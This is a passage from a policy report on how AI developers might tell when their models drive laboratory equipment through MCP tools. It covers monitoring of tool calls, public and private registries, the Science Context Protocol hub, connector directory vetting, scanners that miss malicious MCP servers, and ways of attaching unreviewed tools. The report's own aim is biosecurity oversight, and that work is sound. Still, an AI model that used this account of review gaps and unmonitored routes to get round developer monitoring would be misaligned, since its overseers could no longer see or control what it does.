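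No developer appears to have published a test of whether a monitor can recognise laboratories from their tool calls. Suitable training data may be hard to find, as the Frontier Model Forum warns, but Anthropic is well placed to collect some. With permission from the organisations in its Model Hardware Standard preview, it could check how often a classifier recognised their equipment. It could then run the classifier on tool calls from customers known to do only office work and count the false alarms. Laboratories that volunteer for a preview probably label their equipment better than most, so the results would be a best case.

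The wording of the classifier's instructions would need testing too, as it did when Shi and colleagues had Claude compare descriptions with code.

NIST notes that tools differ in how easily anyone can observe their effects. Some leave logs or transcripts that a monitor can use, while others require new monitoring methods. A laboratory's own records may be more informative than the developer's. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests that government bodies keep audit logs that trace activity across agents and tools, including when an agent runs code or contacts an outside service. Such logs could help a laboratory investigate an accident, but a developer would see them only if the laboratory chose to share them.

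### The costs of monitoring calls

Reading tool calls intrudes on customers more than reading tool definitions does. A definition might reveal that a drug company owns a plate reader, while a month of calls could reveal which concentrations it tested, how often the experiments failed and when it moved on to the next stage, all of which a competitor would like to know. Many of the clues also depend on a sequence of calls, so the developer would have to keep some information from one call to the next, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to store nothing.

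A developer could reduce this disadvantage by keeping conclusions and discarding the calls. An automated monitor might store only a note that an account probably operates a liquid handler, with a confidence score and a date. The note would still be sensitive, but much less so than the experiment. However, staff could not check whether the monitor was right, a problem Anthropic's researchers also had in their study.

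False alarms make the loss of privacy worse. If staff followed up every flag in the first hypothetical case, they would investigate about 37 uninvolved customers for each laboratory they found. A lower false-alarm rate would therefore protect privacy and save work.

Checking calls would also produce many more false alarms than checking tools. A developer whose models made ten million tool calls a day, again a hypothetical figure, would get 10,000 false alarms a day at a rate of 0.1 percent. Combining the evidence from many calls to judge a whole session or account would make more sense, but this is harder when requests arrive separately through the programming interface.

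The harm a false alarm does to a customer depends on how the developer responds. The mildest response is to run a stricter biological filter on the conversation, which most customers working with spreadsheets would never notice. Asking the customer what the tool controls takes a minute. Blocking the tool could stop a business that has nothing to do with biology, and would be hard to justify when most flags are wrong.

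Blocking can be especially harmful when the flag is correct, because experiments cannot always be paused. If the developer stopped a model halfway through a dilution, only some wells would have dye, and the teacher would have to throw the plate away. With living cells or a patient's sample, the loss could be serious. A developer that wants to intervene should do so before the first movement, but at that point it has the fewest calls to judge from.

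## What a registry of tools records

A developer would not need to infer what a tool does from its calls if it could look the tool up before the first one. Registries appear to make this possible, but people use the word for three different things:

- A public registry is a list of servers that anyone can search and almost anyone can join, like a telephone directory.
- A permitted list, which companies often call a private registry, contains the servers that an organisation allows its own staff to use, like the guest list for a party.
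- A hub lists tools and also passes on every call to them, like an old telephone switchboard.

Most discussion of MCP registries concerns public ones, which neither receive calls nor stop a server from running.

### The official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project launched an official public registry as a preview in 2025, and it is still in preview. Its maintainers at launch came from PulseMCP (a directory of MCP servers), GitHub and Anthropic, so at least one AI developer has helped run it. The launch post describes the contents as "self-reported information", which marketplaces can rework and present to their own users.

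A publisher registers a server by submitting a short file named `server.json`. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, the file contains the server's name, its location, instructions for running it and other details such as a description. The location is a web address if the server is remote, or a package if it is local. A package is a bundle of code that a host can download from a site such as npm or PyPI. The registry stores the file but not the server's code, and it accepts servers whose code is secret.

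plr-mcp, the PyLabRobot server, could be registered in this way. The instructions could include `PLR_MCP_BACKEND`, the setting that switches the server from simulation to a real robot. The record would then show that the server can drive a robot, but not which users have one, because each user chooses the setting on their own computer.

#### Why the record has no tool definitions

The record does not list the server's tools, because these can change and a host can request the current list from the server itself.

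MCP's maintainers give this reason most clearly for a related format, the Server Card, a small file that a remote server would publish to describe itself before anyone connects. *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* (dsp-ant, 2026) explains that the card deliberately omits tools and leaves them to the live request. According to its charter from Model Context Protocol, the registry working group coordinates `server.json` with the Server Card format, so the same reasoning probably applies to both.

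Tiwari (2026) reports in *MCP Server Cards* that the Server Card proposal was still open in September. According to Serra, an earlier version of the proposal had a field for tools. Serra's rival draft would let hosts preview a server's tools before connecting. It also lets servers leave out sensitive descriptions, and a drug company might well consider a list of its laboratory equipment sensitive.

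The official registry leaves tools out, which makes sense for engineers who want the current list, but users can't search it for a tool that moves liquid. They can only search for a server whose name or description suggests such a tool, then install or connect to that server and request its list of tools.

#### What control of a name proves

Each server's name begins with a web address written backwards. To use a name beginning `io.github.alice`, a publisher must log in to GitHub as alice. To use one beginning `com.acme`, a publisher must control acme.com, and can prove it by adding a line to the domain's public settings or placing a file on the website, as Model Context Protocol's *Registry CLI Tool* explains. The package must also contain matching information, which makes it harder for publishers to register somebody else's code as their own.

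These checks establish who controls an account or a domain. According to Model Context Protocol's publishing guide, the registry "never reads or writes your code". The owner of example.com can register a server as `com.example/transfer` with the same proof of domain control whether the server moves files, money or liquid.

Several people can also sometimes supply the same proof. When an organisation publishes through GitHub, it uses a token, a kind of password that lets its holder publish or overwrite any server under the organisation's name. The guide warns that by default everyone who can change the project's code may be able to use the token, and explains how to restrict access to it.

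Knowing the publisher still helps in working out what a server controls. A server under the domain of a company that makes liquid handlers is probably for liquid handlers, and a health official who wanted to know more would know whom to ask. A university's domain is a much weaker clue, because university staff work in many fields besides laboratory science.

#### What the maintainers remove

The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. They count one server submitted repeatedly under different names as spam. They keep servers that are buggy or insecure, or that do the same job as another server, because they prefer to let marketplaces set stricter standards. According to Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

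Nothing in the policy concerns laboratory equipment or biology. A server for a pipetting robot breaks none of these rules, and there is no good reason it should. The policy's examples of spam include a server whose description is full of marketing copy and whose code is unrelated to it, so the maintainers could remove some misdescribed tools. They would seldom find such tools themselves, because they leave code scanning to package sites and marketplaces.

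Removing a server from the registry also has a limited effect. The maintainers usually mark its record "deleted" but leave it readable, and each marketplace decides whether to drop the server. Copies already installed keep working.

Publishers cannot currently delete their records from the registry or edit a version once it is public, according to the Model Context Protocol's FAQ. They have to add a new version instead, so anyone, including an investigator, can check what a publisher declared at the time.

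### What a random draw found

Afsar, the independent researcher who sampled local servers at random, also counted the servers in the official registry. In his August 2026 preprint, he reports 24,135 on 22 August, up from 16,548 on 14 July. That is an increase of about 195 a day, so someone looking for laboratory tools would need software to read the entries and would have to repeat the search often.

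Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones that run locally and come from npm. He tried to start each server once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials, and 195 of them (48.8 percent) started. Of the rest, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two packages were no longer available. With a sample of this size, the true share could easily be five percentage points higher or lower, and a second attempt might have started a few more.

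Someone who started each server to list its tools would therefore get no list from about half of this group. Laboratory servers might do worse than average, since some may not start without an instrument attached. The failures also suggest that the maintainers do not often enforce their rule against servers that do not work.

The servers that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8 percent had no annotations. Developers annotated either all of a server's tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). The percentage therefore reflects the habits of fewer than 200 developers and is less precise than the number of tools suggests. Annotations cannot identify physical equipment, so leaving them out does not hide a robot. But a searcher could not save time by looking only at tools annotated as "destructive", because the search would miss the majority of tools, which have no annotations.

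About half of the servers in the whole registry (49.7 percent) are available only remotely. A searcher can list a remote server's tools without installing anything, if the server allows strangers to connect, but cannot download its code to check the list. Remote servers may also disappear quickly. Afsar cites an audit by Padilla in which 41.6 percent of the servers on the public internet were gone three days later.

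Well-known servers start more often than the rest, and more of their tools have annotations. When Afsar tested 24 well-known servers in the same way, two-thirds started and only 41.5 percent of their tools lacked annotations. Someone who tested a search method on well-known servers would probably overestimate how well it would work on an obscure one for a plate reader.

The preprint does not count laboratory tools, and its sample is poorly suited to finding them. Locally run npm servers make up 30.7 percent of the registry, and the sample excluded servers distributed as Python packages. PyLabRobot is a Python library, and scientists often use Python to control instruments, so laboratory servers may be more common among the servers Afsar did not test.

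#### Other public lists

A thorough search would have to cover other lists as well. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 entries from six marketplaces for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* and found that only about half were valid projects. The rest were mostly placeholders, copies or abandoned work. Only 6.9 percent of projects appeared in four or more of the marketplaces, so a search of one would miss many of them.

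A list for a single subject could save much of this effort because it would have far fewer entries to examine. BioContextAI, for example, is a community site for biomedical servers. One of its entries, *protocol-mcp*, connects models to protocols.io, where scientists share laboratory procedures. That server retrieves instructions but does not operate equipment, so a searcher would still have to examine each entry.

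### A vendor, a student and a private company

Registration works best for a vendor's published server. Scispot's *Developer Toolkit* advertises the company's MCP server with the slogan "Control Your Lab with AI". If Scispot registered the server under its own domain, anyone could confirm who had published it and where it ran. But a reader who knew only the slogan might expect the server to control robots, when it is for searching and editing records. The registry does not include the server's list of tools, which would correct that impression.

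Suppose a student writes a 40-line server that switches a plate shaker on and off, and runs it on the computer beside the shaker. The official registry only accepts servers that the public can install or reach, so she would have to publish her code first, and she has no reason to. If she skips MCP and lets Claude run a Python file through the command line, there is no server to register.

The official registry excludes servers on a private network or in a private package store, and its documentation advises companies to run their own registries. A company's registry could record the model of every robot and the room it is in, but the AI developer could not see these records unless the company granted access.

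So the official registry is most informative about the tools that a developer could most easily recognise without it. A vendor wants customers to know what its product does, so it usually describes the product clearly. The student's script and the company's server are harder to recognise from outside, and neither is listed in the registry.

### Private lists of permitted servers

Some hosts can enforce an organisation's list. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works with models from several developers, has a "Registry only" setting meant to allow only servers in the organisation's own registry. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* does not recommend the setting for restricting access, because it checks only a server's name or identifier and users can get round it by editing a file.

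In August 2026 GitHub introduced a stricter method, described in *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). In a central settings file, an administrator identifies remote servers by web address and local servers by the exact command that starts them. The administrator can also identify servers by name, but GitHub calls this a convenience and not a security control, since users can rename servers. Copilot blocks any server whose configuration it cannot interpret.

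Amp, another coding assistant, checks each server against the organisation's registry on the machine that starts the server. If the machine cannot reach the registry, Amp blocks every server, according to its *MCP Registry Allowlist*. This is sensible for security, but a laboratory that lost its internet connection overnight might be unable to start its instruments' servers in the morning.

Each of these methods identifies a server by its name, its address or the command that starts it, and none checks what the server does. The setting that connects plr-mcp to a real robot is separate from the command, so one entry would probably permit both the simulator and the robot. An author could also change the code behind a command without changing the command.

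A permitted list is still useful to a laboratory. A university could let students' accounts search the sample database but leave the liquid handler's server off the list. The administrator who writes the list knows what equipment is on the bench and can choose well. But the model's developer learns nothing from those choices, and the list does not restrain the people who control it.

#### If hosts accepted only registered servers

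If all the popular hosts refused to run servers missing from the official registry, each server would have an accountable publisher and a lasting record of what that publisher had declared. The registry's maintainers could also stop a harmful server on many computers at once by marking it deleted, which they cannot do now.

Under the rule, a drug company would have to publish the private server for its robots or stop using it. Hosts would almost certainly make an exception for companies' private lists, and each company would then approve its own servers, much as it does today. The student could publish her shaker script, but creating a record takes only a few minutes and nobody reviews it, so a host would learn little about the script's purpose from its registration.

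People could also easily avoid registration without intending to deceive anyone. Customers who reach a model through the programming interface often write their own hosts, and could leave the check out. A host that gave the model a command line would run any script the model called through it. The official registry's designers do not want hosts to use it directly, and expect them to go through marketplaces.

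A developer could try to enforce the rule on its own computers, but it would not know which record to look up. Ordinary function calling does not include the registered name of the server behind a tool, and unrelated servers can use the same tool name. The developer would have to require customers to include the registered name with each tool and trust them to give the right one.

The rule would therefore help most in tracing the tools of people who use ready-made applications, whose developers already maintain directories of connectors. It would help much less with a person who writes both the tool and the host.

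### A record of physical effects

The official registry has no standard field for whether a server can affect the physical world. A publisher could add one without waiting for a change to the format, because the registry accepts up to 4 kilobytes of a publisher's own information with each record. An entry for the teacher's food-dye robot might look like this:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol.registry/publisher-provided": {
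    "physicalEffects": "yes",
    "equipment": "liquid handler",
    "biologicalEffects": "depends on the user"
  }
}
```

MCP Tool Shop's *MCP Tool Registry*, a small community project, already lets entries declare a tool's side effects, and the default is that a tool has none. The Science Context Protocol, a standard for laboratories, goes further with a field that marks an experiment as "dry" (done on computers), "wet" (done with real materials) or "hybrid".

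Most authors could answer the question about physical effects when they publish. Someone who writes a server for a centrifuge knows that it spins one. The answer for any code runner would have to be "depends", as it would for plr-mcp, which simulates its instruments by default.

The question about biological effects is much harder to answer. A successful order through a server that sells synthetic DNA always results in a biological product, but a developer writing a liquid-handling server cannot know whether a customer will fill the wells with dye or bacteria. If a single field covered both physical and biological effects, many developers would have to guess. It would be better to make the physical question standard and let developers answer the biological one only when the answer is the same for every use.

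A field in the published record would stay as it was, with the publisher's name on it, whereas an annotation comes from the server and a customer can change it in their own copy of the server. A false answer in the record would therefore leave evidence, which might deter a company with a reputation to protect but would not deter someone who never registers.

Existing records would improve slowly because publishers would have to issue a new version to add the field, and most rarely revise their records. Afsar cites research by Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days and found that publishers rewrote the descriptions of only 8.6 percent.

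The registry's rules allow a subregistry, a marketplace that republishes the official records, to add its own information, according to the Model Context Protocol's guide for such services. A biosecurity institute could run a subregistry and label the servers that operate laboratory equipment. Public laboratory servers are rare enough that a few people could check them by hand once they had found them. The labels would not depend on server authors' honesty, and they would give AI developers a set of known laboratory tools for testing their classifiers, which they currently lack.

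The label would still have to reach the developer. A host sends tool definitions to the model but is not required to include the registry record. Matching a tool to its record is easiest when the developer's own systems connect to a remote server, because the developer can then search the registry for the server's web address. This suits the many servers that exist only remotely, but not a liquid handler on a laboratory's own network. The liquid handler's server usually runs on a nearby computer, and the developer never receives an address.

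### The Science Context Protocol

A hub avoids the matching problem because the calls pass through it. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory designed the Science Context Protocol (SCP) around a hub. In *SCP*, Jiang, Lou and colleagues (2025) argue that MCP can carry instrument commands but has no standard way to represent equipment or a whole experiment. SCP extends MCP to represent both.

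When an SCP server starts up in a laboratory, it registers its instruments and tools with the hub, listing each one's capabilities, required inputs and side effects. It then regularly reports whether the devices are working. ThothOP, a server on the laboratory's public platform, has 58 tools for steps such as pipetting, mixing and centrifuging.

A scientist gives the hub a goal, and the hub proposes up to three plans. The scientist chooses one, and the hub converts it into a list of single operations, sends each to the right server and stores the list. Every request includes the user's credentials and an experiment number. After a physical step, the hub checks the device's acknowledgement and sensor readings to confirm that the step happened.

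Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with fluorescent proteins. A scientist asks for a brighter version of one, and design software proposes and ranks variants. Other servers turn the best designs into laboratory procedures, robots carry these out, and a plate reader measures how brightly the resulting proteins glow. The hub keeps the goal, the designs, the procedure and the measurements under one experiment number. In an ordinary laboratory, that information might be split between a notebook, a design program and a robot's log.

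The table compares the hub with the developer of an outside model that a scientist has connected to it. SCP reuses some of MCP's code for compatibility, so such a connection should be possible.

| | SCP hub | Developer of the outside model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | Yes, with side effects | Yes, as the host passes it on |
| Inputs | Yes, for every step | Only those the model writes |
| Result | Yes, with device readings | Only what comes back to the model |
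| Code | Stays on the laboratory's server | No |
| Device | Yes, with its current status | Only if the text names it |
| Material | As the procedure lists it | Only if the text names it |
| Purpose | The stated goal | Only if the user explains it |

The hub's extra information goes to whoever operates it. Jiang and colleagues describe logs for researchers and access controls for institutions, but no reports to the company that developed the model. If a scientist asked Claude to run the fluorescent protein experiment and Claude passed the goal to the hub in one call, Anthropic might receive that goal and a summary of the results, while the hub recorded hundreds of robot movements.

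The operator and the developer can be the same organisation. The Shanghai laboratory trains language models and also runs the public platform, so it could hold both halves of the record when scientists use its models there. But SCP is open source, so any institution can run its own hub and hold the record itself, in which case the Shanghai laboratory does not have it.

Some of the information a hub holds is unverified. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Scientific Intelligence Context Protocol (SCP)*, an experiment comes with a name, a priority and a label of "dry", "wet" or "hybrid". A hub could compare the label with the devices in use and flag a "dry" experiment that sent commands to a pipetting robot, but the published design does not include this check. To identify the material in a tube, the hub relies on the procedure and on the person who filled the tube.

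There is also little evidence that SCP works well. Jiang and colleagues describe four case studies but do not measure how often the hub's plans succeeded or its checks caught mistakes, and The Decoder cautioned that the scenarios had not yet been proven in practice. A hub cannot record work that bypasses it, such as a run started from the instrument's own control panel. Companies may also hesitate to send details of unpublished research through a hub run by another institution.

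With Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, the model reads a device's description, so the model's developer may receive it too. An SCP hub can hold a far more complete account that the developer never receives.

An SCP hub could help an outside developer without sharing that account by labeling each result "wet" or "dry". The developer could then tell a student's simulation from a teacher's robot and learn nothing else about the experiment, but would have to trust the hub's operator to label the results correctly.

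## Vetting connectors before they are offered to users

A registry publishes almost anything a tool's author submits. Vetting means someone other than the author examines the tool and can refuse to list it. The companies behind popular hosts are best placed to do this because they run the directories where their users look for connectors. Review also gives an AI developer a rare chance to ask a tool's author what the tool does and withhold a listing until the author answers.

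### What the directories check

Anthropic runs one directory for all of Claude's applications. Anthropic's *Submitting to the Connectors Directory* describes the form for remote servers; local servers have a separate form. The submitter gives the server's web address, its main uses, whether it reads or changes data, and who owns the service behind it. They must also supply a test account, confirm that they have run every tool, and acknowledge seven policies. Anthropic's portal collects the tool definitions directly from the server.

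Anthropic then scans the server automatically and, by default, lists it as a "Community" connector. According to Anthropic, an automated process later selects connectors that seem highly useful, and these go through a slower "Verified" review in which a reviewer runs each tool. A connector can therefore reach Claude's users before anyone at Anthropic has tried it. In an earlier version of *Connector verification*, Anthropic said it had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security", but it now tells users that verification "isn't a security audit".

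OpenAI opened its directory to outside submissions on 17 December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now calls the listed products plugins, a name it also used in 2023. OpenAI asks for more evidence than Anthropic does. *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify their identity, prove that they control the server's domain and record a video of the plugin in use. They must also write five test requests that the plugin should carry out and three that it should not.

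Microsoft handles MCP servers through an older programme for business software. It accepts them only from verified publishers, who must package each server as a connector for its Power Platform and meet its marketplace policies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Company details and a contact | Verified person or business |
| Server's domain | Author must own or control it, without technical proof | Author must prove control |
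| Testing | Automatic scan, with human tests for some connectors | Automatic checks and a review team |
| Barred uses | Moving money, most AI-made media, advertising | Money transfers, digital sales, a long list of goods |
| Laboratory equipment | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Biological orders | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Both companies also apply their general usage policies, which forbid work on biological weapons. A reviewer could use these policies to reject an openly dangerous connector, but they are little help in judging a connector for an ordinary pipetting robot, which has many uses.

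#### How the rules would apply to a laboratory

Anthropic's directory policy (2026) excludes software that "executes financial transactions on behalf of users" unless the company has agreed in writing. A supplier's connector that placed a paid order for the green fluorescent protein gene would probably fail, but one that only saved the sequence for a scientist to order later would probably pass.

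OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* allow plugins to sell physical goods and do not list synthetic DNA among the prohibited ones. They do prohibit antibiotics, as prescription drugs. Laboratories use antibiotics to select bacteria, so a reviewer might question a supplier of ordinary reagents before a supplier of synthetic DNA. Most plugins must send buyers to the seller's own website to pay, so a person would complete the DNA order. Both companies' payment rules could prevent a model from buying something by accident, but they would not stop a customer who wanted to buy it.

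Neither company's rules bar a connector for a liquid handler, and some of their design rules would make one easier to recognise. OpenAI does not let authors hide many operations behind one generic tool, so IvoryOS's catch-all `execute-task` would have to become separate tools with names such as `dispense_dye`. OpenAI would probably object to OpenMHP's eleven all-purpose tools for the same reason. Splitting them up would give OpenAI more information but make the model's instructions much longer.

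Both companies require annotations, and both require descriptions to match what tools do. Claude's applications can run a tool annotated as read-only without asking the user to confirm each call, but they always ask before running one annotated as destructive. Checking the annotations therefore matters more for these applications than for the many open-source hosts that ignore them.

### Routes that skip review

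Claude users can add a custom connector, which Anthropic has not reviewed, by entering its web address. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* describes this feature as available on every plan, though free users can add only one. Listed and custom connectors use the same technology, so a connector that Anthropic refused to list would still work for anyone who had its address.

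ChatGPT has a similar route for paying users and education accounts. The feature, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes as "powerful but dangerous", lets users attach remote servers whose tools can make changes. By default, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before making such changes, but a user can have it remember an approval for the rest of a conversation.

A liquid handler's server often runs on a computer inside the laboratory, with no public web address. OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* explains how a "tunnel" can link ChatGPT to a server on a private network, and Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation* describes an equivalent for Claude. A teacher could use one to connect the food-dye robot without publishing anything. The teacher would give OpenAI an identifier for the tunnel instead of the server's web address.

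Customers who use the programming interface don't need a listing either, because their own software supplies the tools. Scientists who can program are likely to choose this route for unusual instruments, because no directory will have connectors for such equipment.

Developers have good reasons to keep these routes open. Authors need a way to test a connector before they submit it, and both companies tell them to. A drug company may also want to connect a private sample database that it has no reason to offer to the public.

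Some organisations do their own vetting. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner normally has to add a connector before colleagues can use it, and companies that use Benchling can have an administrator approve connections to their records. Dartmouth College reviews third-party applications for security risk and compliance with its policies. Once it approves an application, other users can install it without another review unless the application's scope changes.

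### What a reviewer would ask about a liquid handler

Suppose a company submits a connector that lets schools run food-dye experiments on a liquid handler. To understand its physical effects, a reviewer would need answers to at least four questions.

| Question | What the reviewer could check from a desk | What varies between laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Which device does it control? | The makes it supports, from its manual or code | The machine attached |
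| Is the device simulated or real? | Whether it can drive real equipment, and whether it marks simulated results | The setting in use |
| Who can load materials? | Almost nothing | Who has keys, training and access to samples |
| Who approves a run? | Whether the server waits for an approval, and from which accounts | Whether the approver understands the experiment |

The easiest thing to establish is which device a connector controls. There is little doubt when a manufacturer supplies a connector for its own robot, and a reviewer can read the manual to resolve any that remains. The device is less definite for a server like plr-mcp, which has working connections to machines from three manufacturers.

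A test account may not show a reviewer whether a connector controls real equipment. Both companies want an account with sample data, and OpenAI also wants it to work without access to a private network. A careful author would connect the account to a simulator, because a stranger should not be able to start a robotic arm with no one beside it. The reviewer would then see every tool succeed even though no liquid had moved. The video that OpenAI requires could help, because footage of a moving arm would show that the connector can operate a real one.

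The company that made the connector usually cannot say who loads the robot, because each school decides that for itself. But a remote laboratory could give one answer for all its customers, because its own staff load the machines. A reviewer could also ask for the laboratory's written procedures.

A reviewer could test the approval step by asking the model to start a run from a student's account and checking that the server holds the run until a teacher's account releases it. But in a small laboratory, one person may control both accounts. The confirmation box in Claude or ChatGPT does not solve this, since the person who clicks it is normally the one who asked for the run.

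A directory approves a connector once for all its users, while every row of the table contains something that differs between laboratories. A university's own reviewer could inspect the bench in person, but a rule like Dartmouth's could still let one approval cover very different laboratories. If the university approved the connector for a teaching room, a research group in another building could install it for samples the reviewer had never considered.

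### How well automatic scanners work

Automatic scanning makes vetting affordable, and Anthropic relies on it for most of its directory, but the independent evidence on security scanners for MCP servers is discouraging. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 servers and got 37,288 running, using software to repair broken ones. Afsar, who summarises the study, reports that manual checks confirmed fewer than half of the scanner alerts the researchers sampled.

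More than half of those alerts were false alarms. The figure does not show how many dangerous servers the scanners missed, but *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) provides some evidence. It found that one widely known scanner flagged only 4 of 120 servers that the researchers had built to be malicious. Neither result covers the scanners that Anthropic and OpenAI use, and neither company appears to have published an accuracy figure.

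Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, built a security scanner and ran it on servers from four public registries. It identified 833 servers with exploitable code flaws and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions, both of which could harm the person who installs the server. A well-made connector for a pipetting robot has neither problem, so even a perfect security scanner would pass it without recording that it moves liquid.

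A directory could separately check for connectors that control laboratory equipment, and this might be more accurate than checking for malicious ones. Developers of commercial connectors want customers to find their products, so they usually name the robot. Software would only need to flag the few submissions that contain words such as "pipette" or "thermocycler" for a person to review.

### When a connector changes after approval

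A remote server runs on its author's computers, so the author can replace its code after approval without anyone noticing. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company scans each published server daily and compares its tools with their approved definitions. New tools stay unavailable until they pass automatic checks, and a changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes.

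But OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". An author can therefore rewrite the server's code without review, and the change reaches users immediately, as long as the definition stays the same. An author who moves the server to a different domain must submit a new plugin.

The schools' connector could change in this way without the company deceiving anyone. Suppose its `transfer` tool controls only a simulator when the company applies and a reviewer approves the connector. The next term, the company connects the tool to a real robot. The tool's name, description, inputs and annotations are unchanged and still accurate, so the daily scan finds no difference, and the approval now covers a robot that no reviewer has considered.

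Anthropic's policy provides for continuing reviews, but the company warns that authors can change even a Verified connector's tools after verification, so users cannot be sure that the current tools are the ones Anthropic reviewed. Microsoft may be stricter about changes to tool definitions. StackOne, a company that sells connection software, reports that one type of Microsoft agent has a fixed list of tools by default, and that to change the list, authors must republish the agent and have it validated again. But a fixed list would not show whether the code behind a tool had changed.

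#### Why stable descriptions are weak evidence

Few servers in the official registry rewrite their descriptions. Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) found that 3.3 percent did so over 30 days and 8.6 percent over 89 days. A reviewer might conclude that approvals stay valid for a long time.

The figures cover only the text of each server's short description, not the definitions of its tools. A server's code can also change while that text stays the same, as happened with the schools' connector. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026, but nobody can use them to measure how often tools change because the registry omits tool definitions.

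Bharti also tested whether a reviewer with little time could focus on servers that had changed often in the past. Rechecking the 5 percent that had changed most often would have caught about 20 percent of the already known servers that later changed their descriptions. It would have caught about 10 percent of all servers that did, because roughly half of the changes were on new servers, which had no history to rank. A directory would do better to choose which connectors to recheck by what they can do, starting with the few that operate equipment.

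Reviewers can check code more easily when a server runs locally, because its author distributes a package. They can keep the approved version and compare the next one with it. But Afsar found that servers available only remotely rose from 42.6 to 49.7 percent of the registry between 14 July and 22 August 2026, although he cautions that two counts do not establish a trend.

### What happened in the Chrome Web Store

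Google has reviewed Chrome extensions for much longer than anyone has reviewed connectors. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) uses historical records to study extensions that contained malware, broke the store's policies or had known security flaws. Almost 350 million users had installed such extensions over about three years. Those with malware had stayed in the store for 380 days on average. Half of those with known flaws were still available and vulnerable two years after the flaws became public.

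These results show that dangerous software can pass a large company's review and remain available for a long time. The researchers could not count the extensions that Google had refused or that authors never bothered to submit, so the results do not show that review is useless. The average of 380 days also leaves out any undetected malware.

Connectors are harder to review than extensions in one respect. Google now requires an extension's code to be in the package its author submits, though it was still phasing in this rule during the study. A directory could not impose the same rule on remote connectors without running every server itself. Most remote connectors depend on their authors' own databases and services, and one for a liquid handler depends on a machine in a particular room.

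### Whether vetting is worth the effort

Vetting mainly affects what people choose by default. According to Anthropic, Claude can suggest any listed connector during a conversation when it seems relevant to the task, and the directory ranks connectors by usage. OpenAI may promote plugins that prove useful and popular, though it says few will be promoted when first published.

These defaults could help AI developers see what laboratory equipment their models control, without forcing anyone to use them. A scientist who finds a good connector from the maker of her liquid handler has less reason to write her own script with a tool called "run next step". If she uses the connector and the directory requires clear names and separate tools, the developer receives the make of the robot, and perhaps the volumes, in every call. This would work best for common machines, since a manufacturer is unlikely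 to build a connector for an instrument that few laboratories own.

Unlike a registry, a listing also lets the developer know which connector each call belongs to, because the developer's own application makes the connection. If a reviewer had marked a connector as operating laboratory equipment, the developer could apply its biological safeguards from the first call, without needing a classifier to infer what the tool was.

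The simplest improvement would be to ask connector authors whether any of their tools moves equipment or orders biological material. Anthropic's form already has a question about personal health data and could include this one. Anthropic and OpenAI already make special rules for software that moves money, so they accept that some effects in the world deserve separate treatment. Authors would have a stake in the answer they give. Under Anthropic's directory terms, they guarantee that the ordinary use of their software is lawful and follows Anthropic's policy, and OpenAI verifies each author's identity. A company that answered falsely could lose its listing.

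Human review is expensive, and Anthropic pays for it because listings are free. Neither company promises authors a decision by a set date. Few reviewers can judge an experimental procedure, and a long wait would be hardest on small companies and university groups. But laboratory connectors are rare enough that a developer could afford to have a specialist review them all and leave weather and calendar tools to the automatic scan.

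Strict rules could leave Anthropic knowing less about the equipment its models control. If it barred laboratory equipment from its directory, as it bars money transfers, laboratories would attach the same servers as custom connectors, and Anthropic would have asked nothing about them. Anthropic would do better to list laboratory connectors with a label and refuse only those whose authors could not explain what equipment the connectors control.

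Vetting does little to stop someone who intends harm, because that person can attach a private tool without submitting it for review. Developers could extend part of the process to these custom connectors. ChatGPT already shows a risk warning when a user adds one, and OpenAI could use the same screen to ask whether the server operates physical equipment. Most scientists would answer truthfully, and the developer would learn about many tools that no directory lists. But customers who write their own software for the API would never see that screen.

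## Having laboratories, suppliers and instruments identify themselves

Customers who write their own software still have accounts with the developer and know what equipment is in their laboratory, so they could declare it. The supplier or instrument that carries out a request could report it, or a device could prove its identity with a digital signature.

### What a customer could declare

A developer could ask every new customer whether its software will operate laboratory equipment or order biological materials. A school might answer that it has one Hamilton STAR liquid handler for food-dye experiments. The developer would store the answer with the account, so it would apply to every later call, including those that involve Python scripts or tools described only as "runs the next step". The developer could also keep answers from customers with zero data retention, because a statement about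 equipment is not a prompt. If the school used the model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS would have to ask the question and pass the answer to the developer.

A single declaration for a whole account is imprecise, since a university may use the same account for essay feedback and for a robot. The university could give the robot's software a separate API key, the password-like code sent with each request, and declare only that key as used for laboratory equipment. The developer would then know which requests came from the laboratory without inspecting their contents.

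Only the customer vouches for this information, and some customers risk much more than others by answering falsely. A drug company that concealed its robots could lose access to a model that many of its projects depend on, and might be liable for breach of contract, while someone who opened an account last week with a payment card would lose very little.

The developer would also have to notice the false answer, and declarations make that harder in one way. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts operate laboratory equipment, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Without declarations, it flags 950 laboratories and 999 other customers, so about half its flags are correct. If 900 of the laboratories declare their equipment, the classifier flags 95 of the remaining 100 and the same 999 other customers, so about 9 percent of its flags are correct.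 Most of those 95 laboratories probably forgot or misread the question, so the developer should ask again when the classifier contradicts a customer's answer. The developer could still use the 900 honest answers to test the classifier.

#### Asking an institution to vouch

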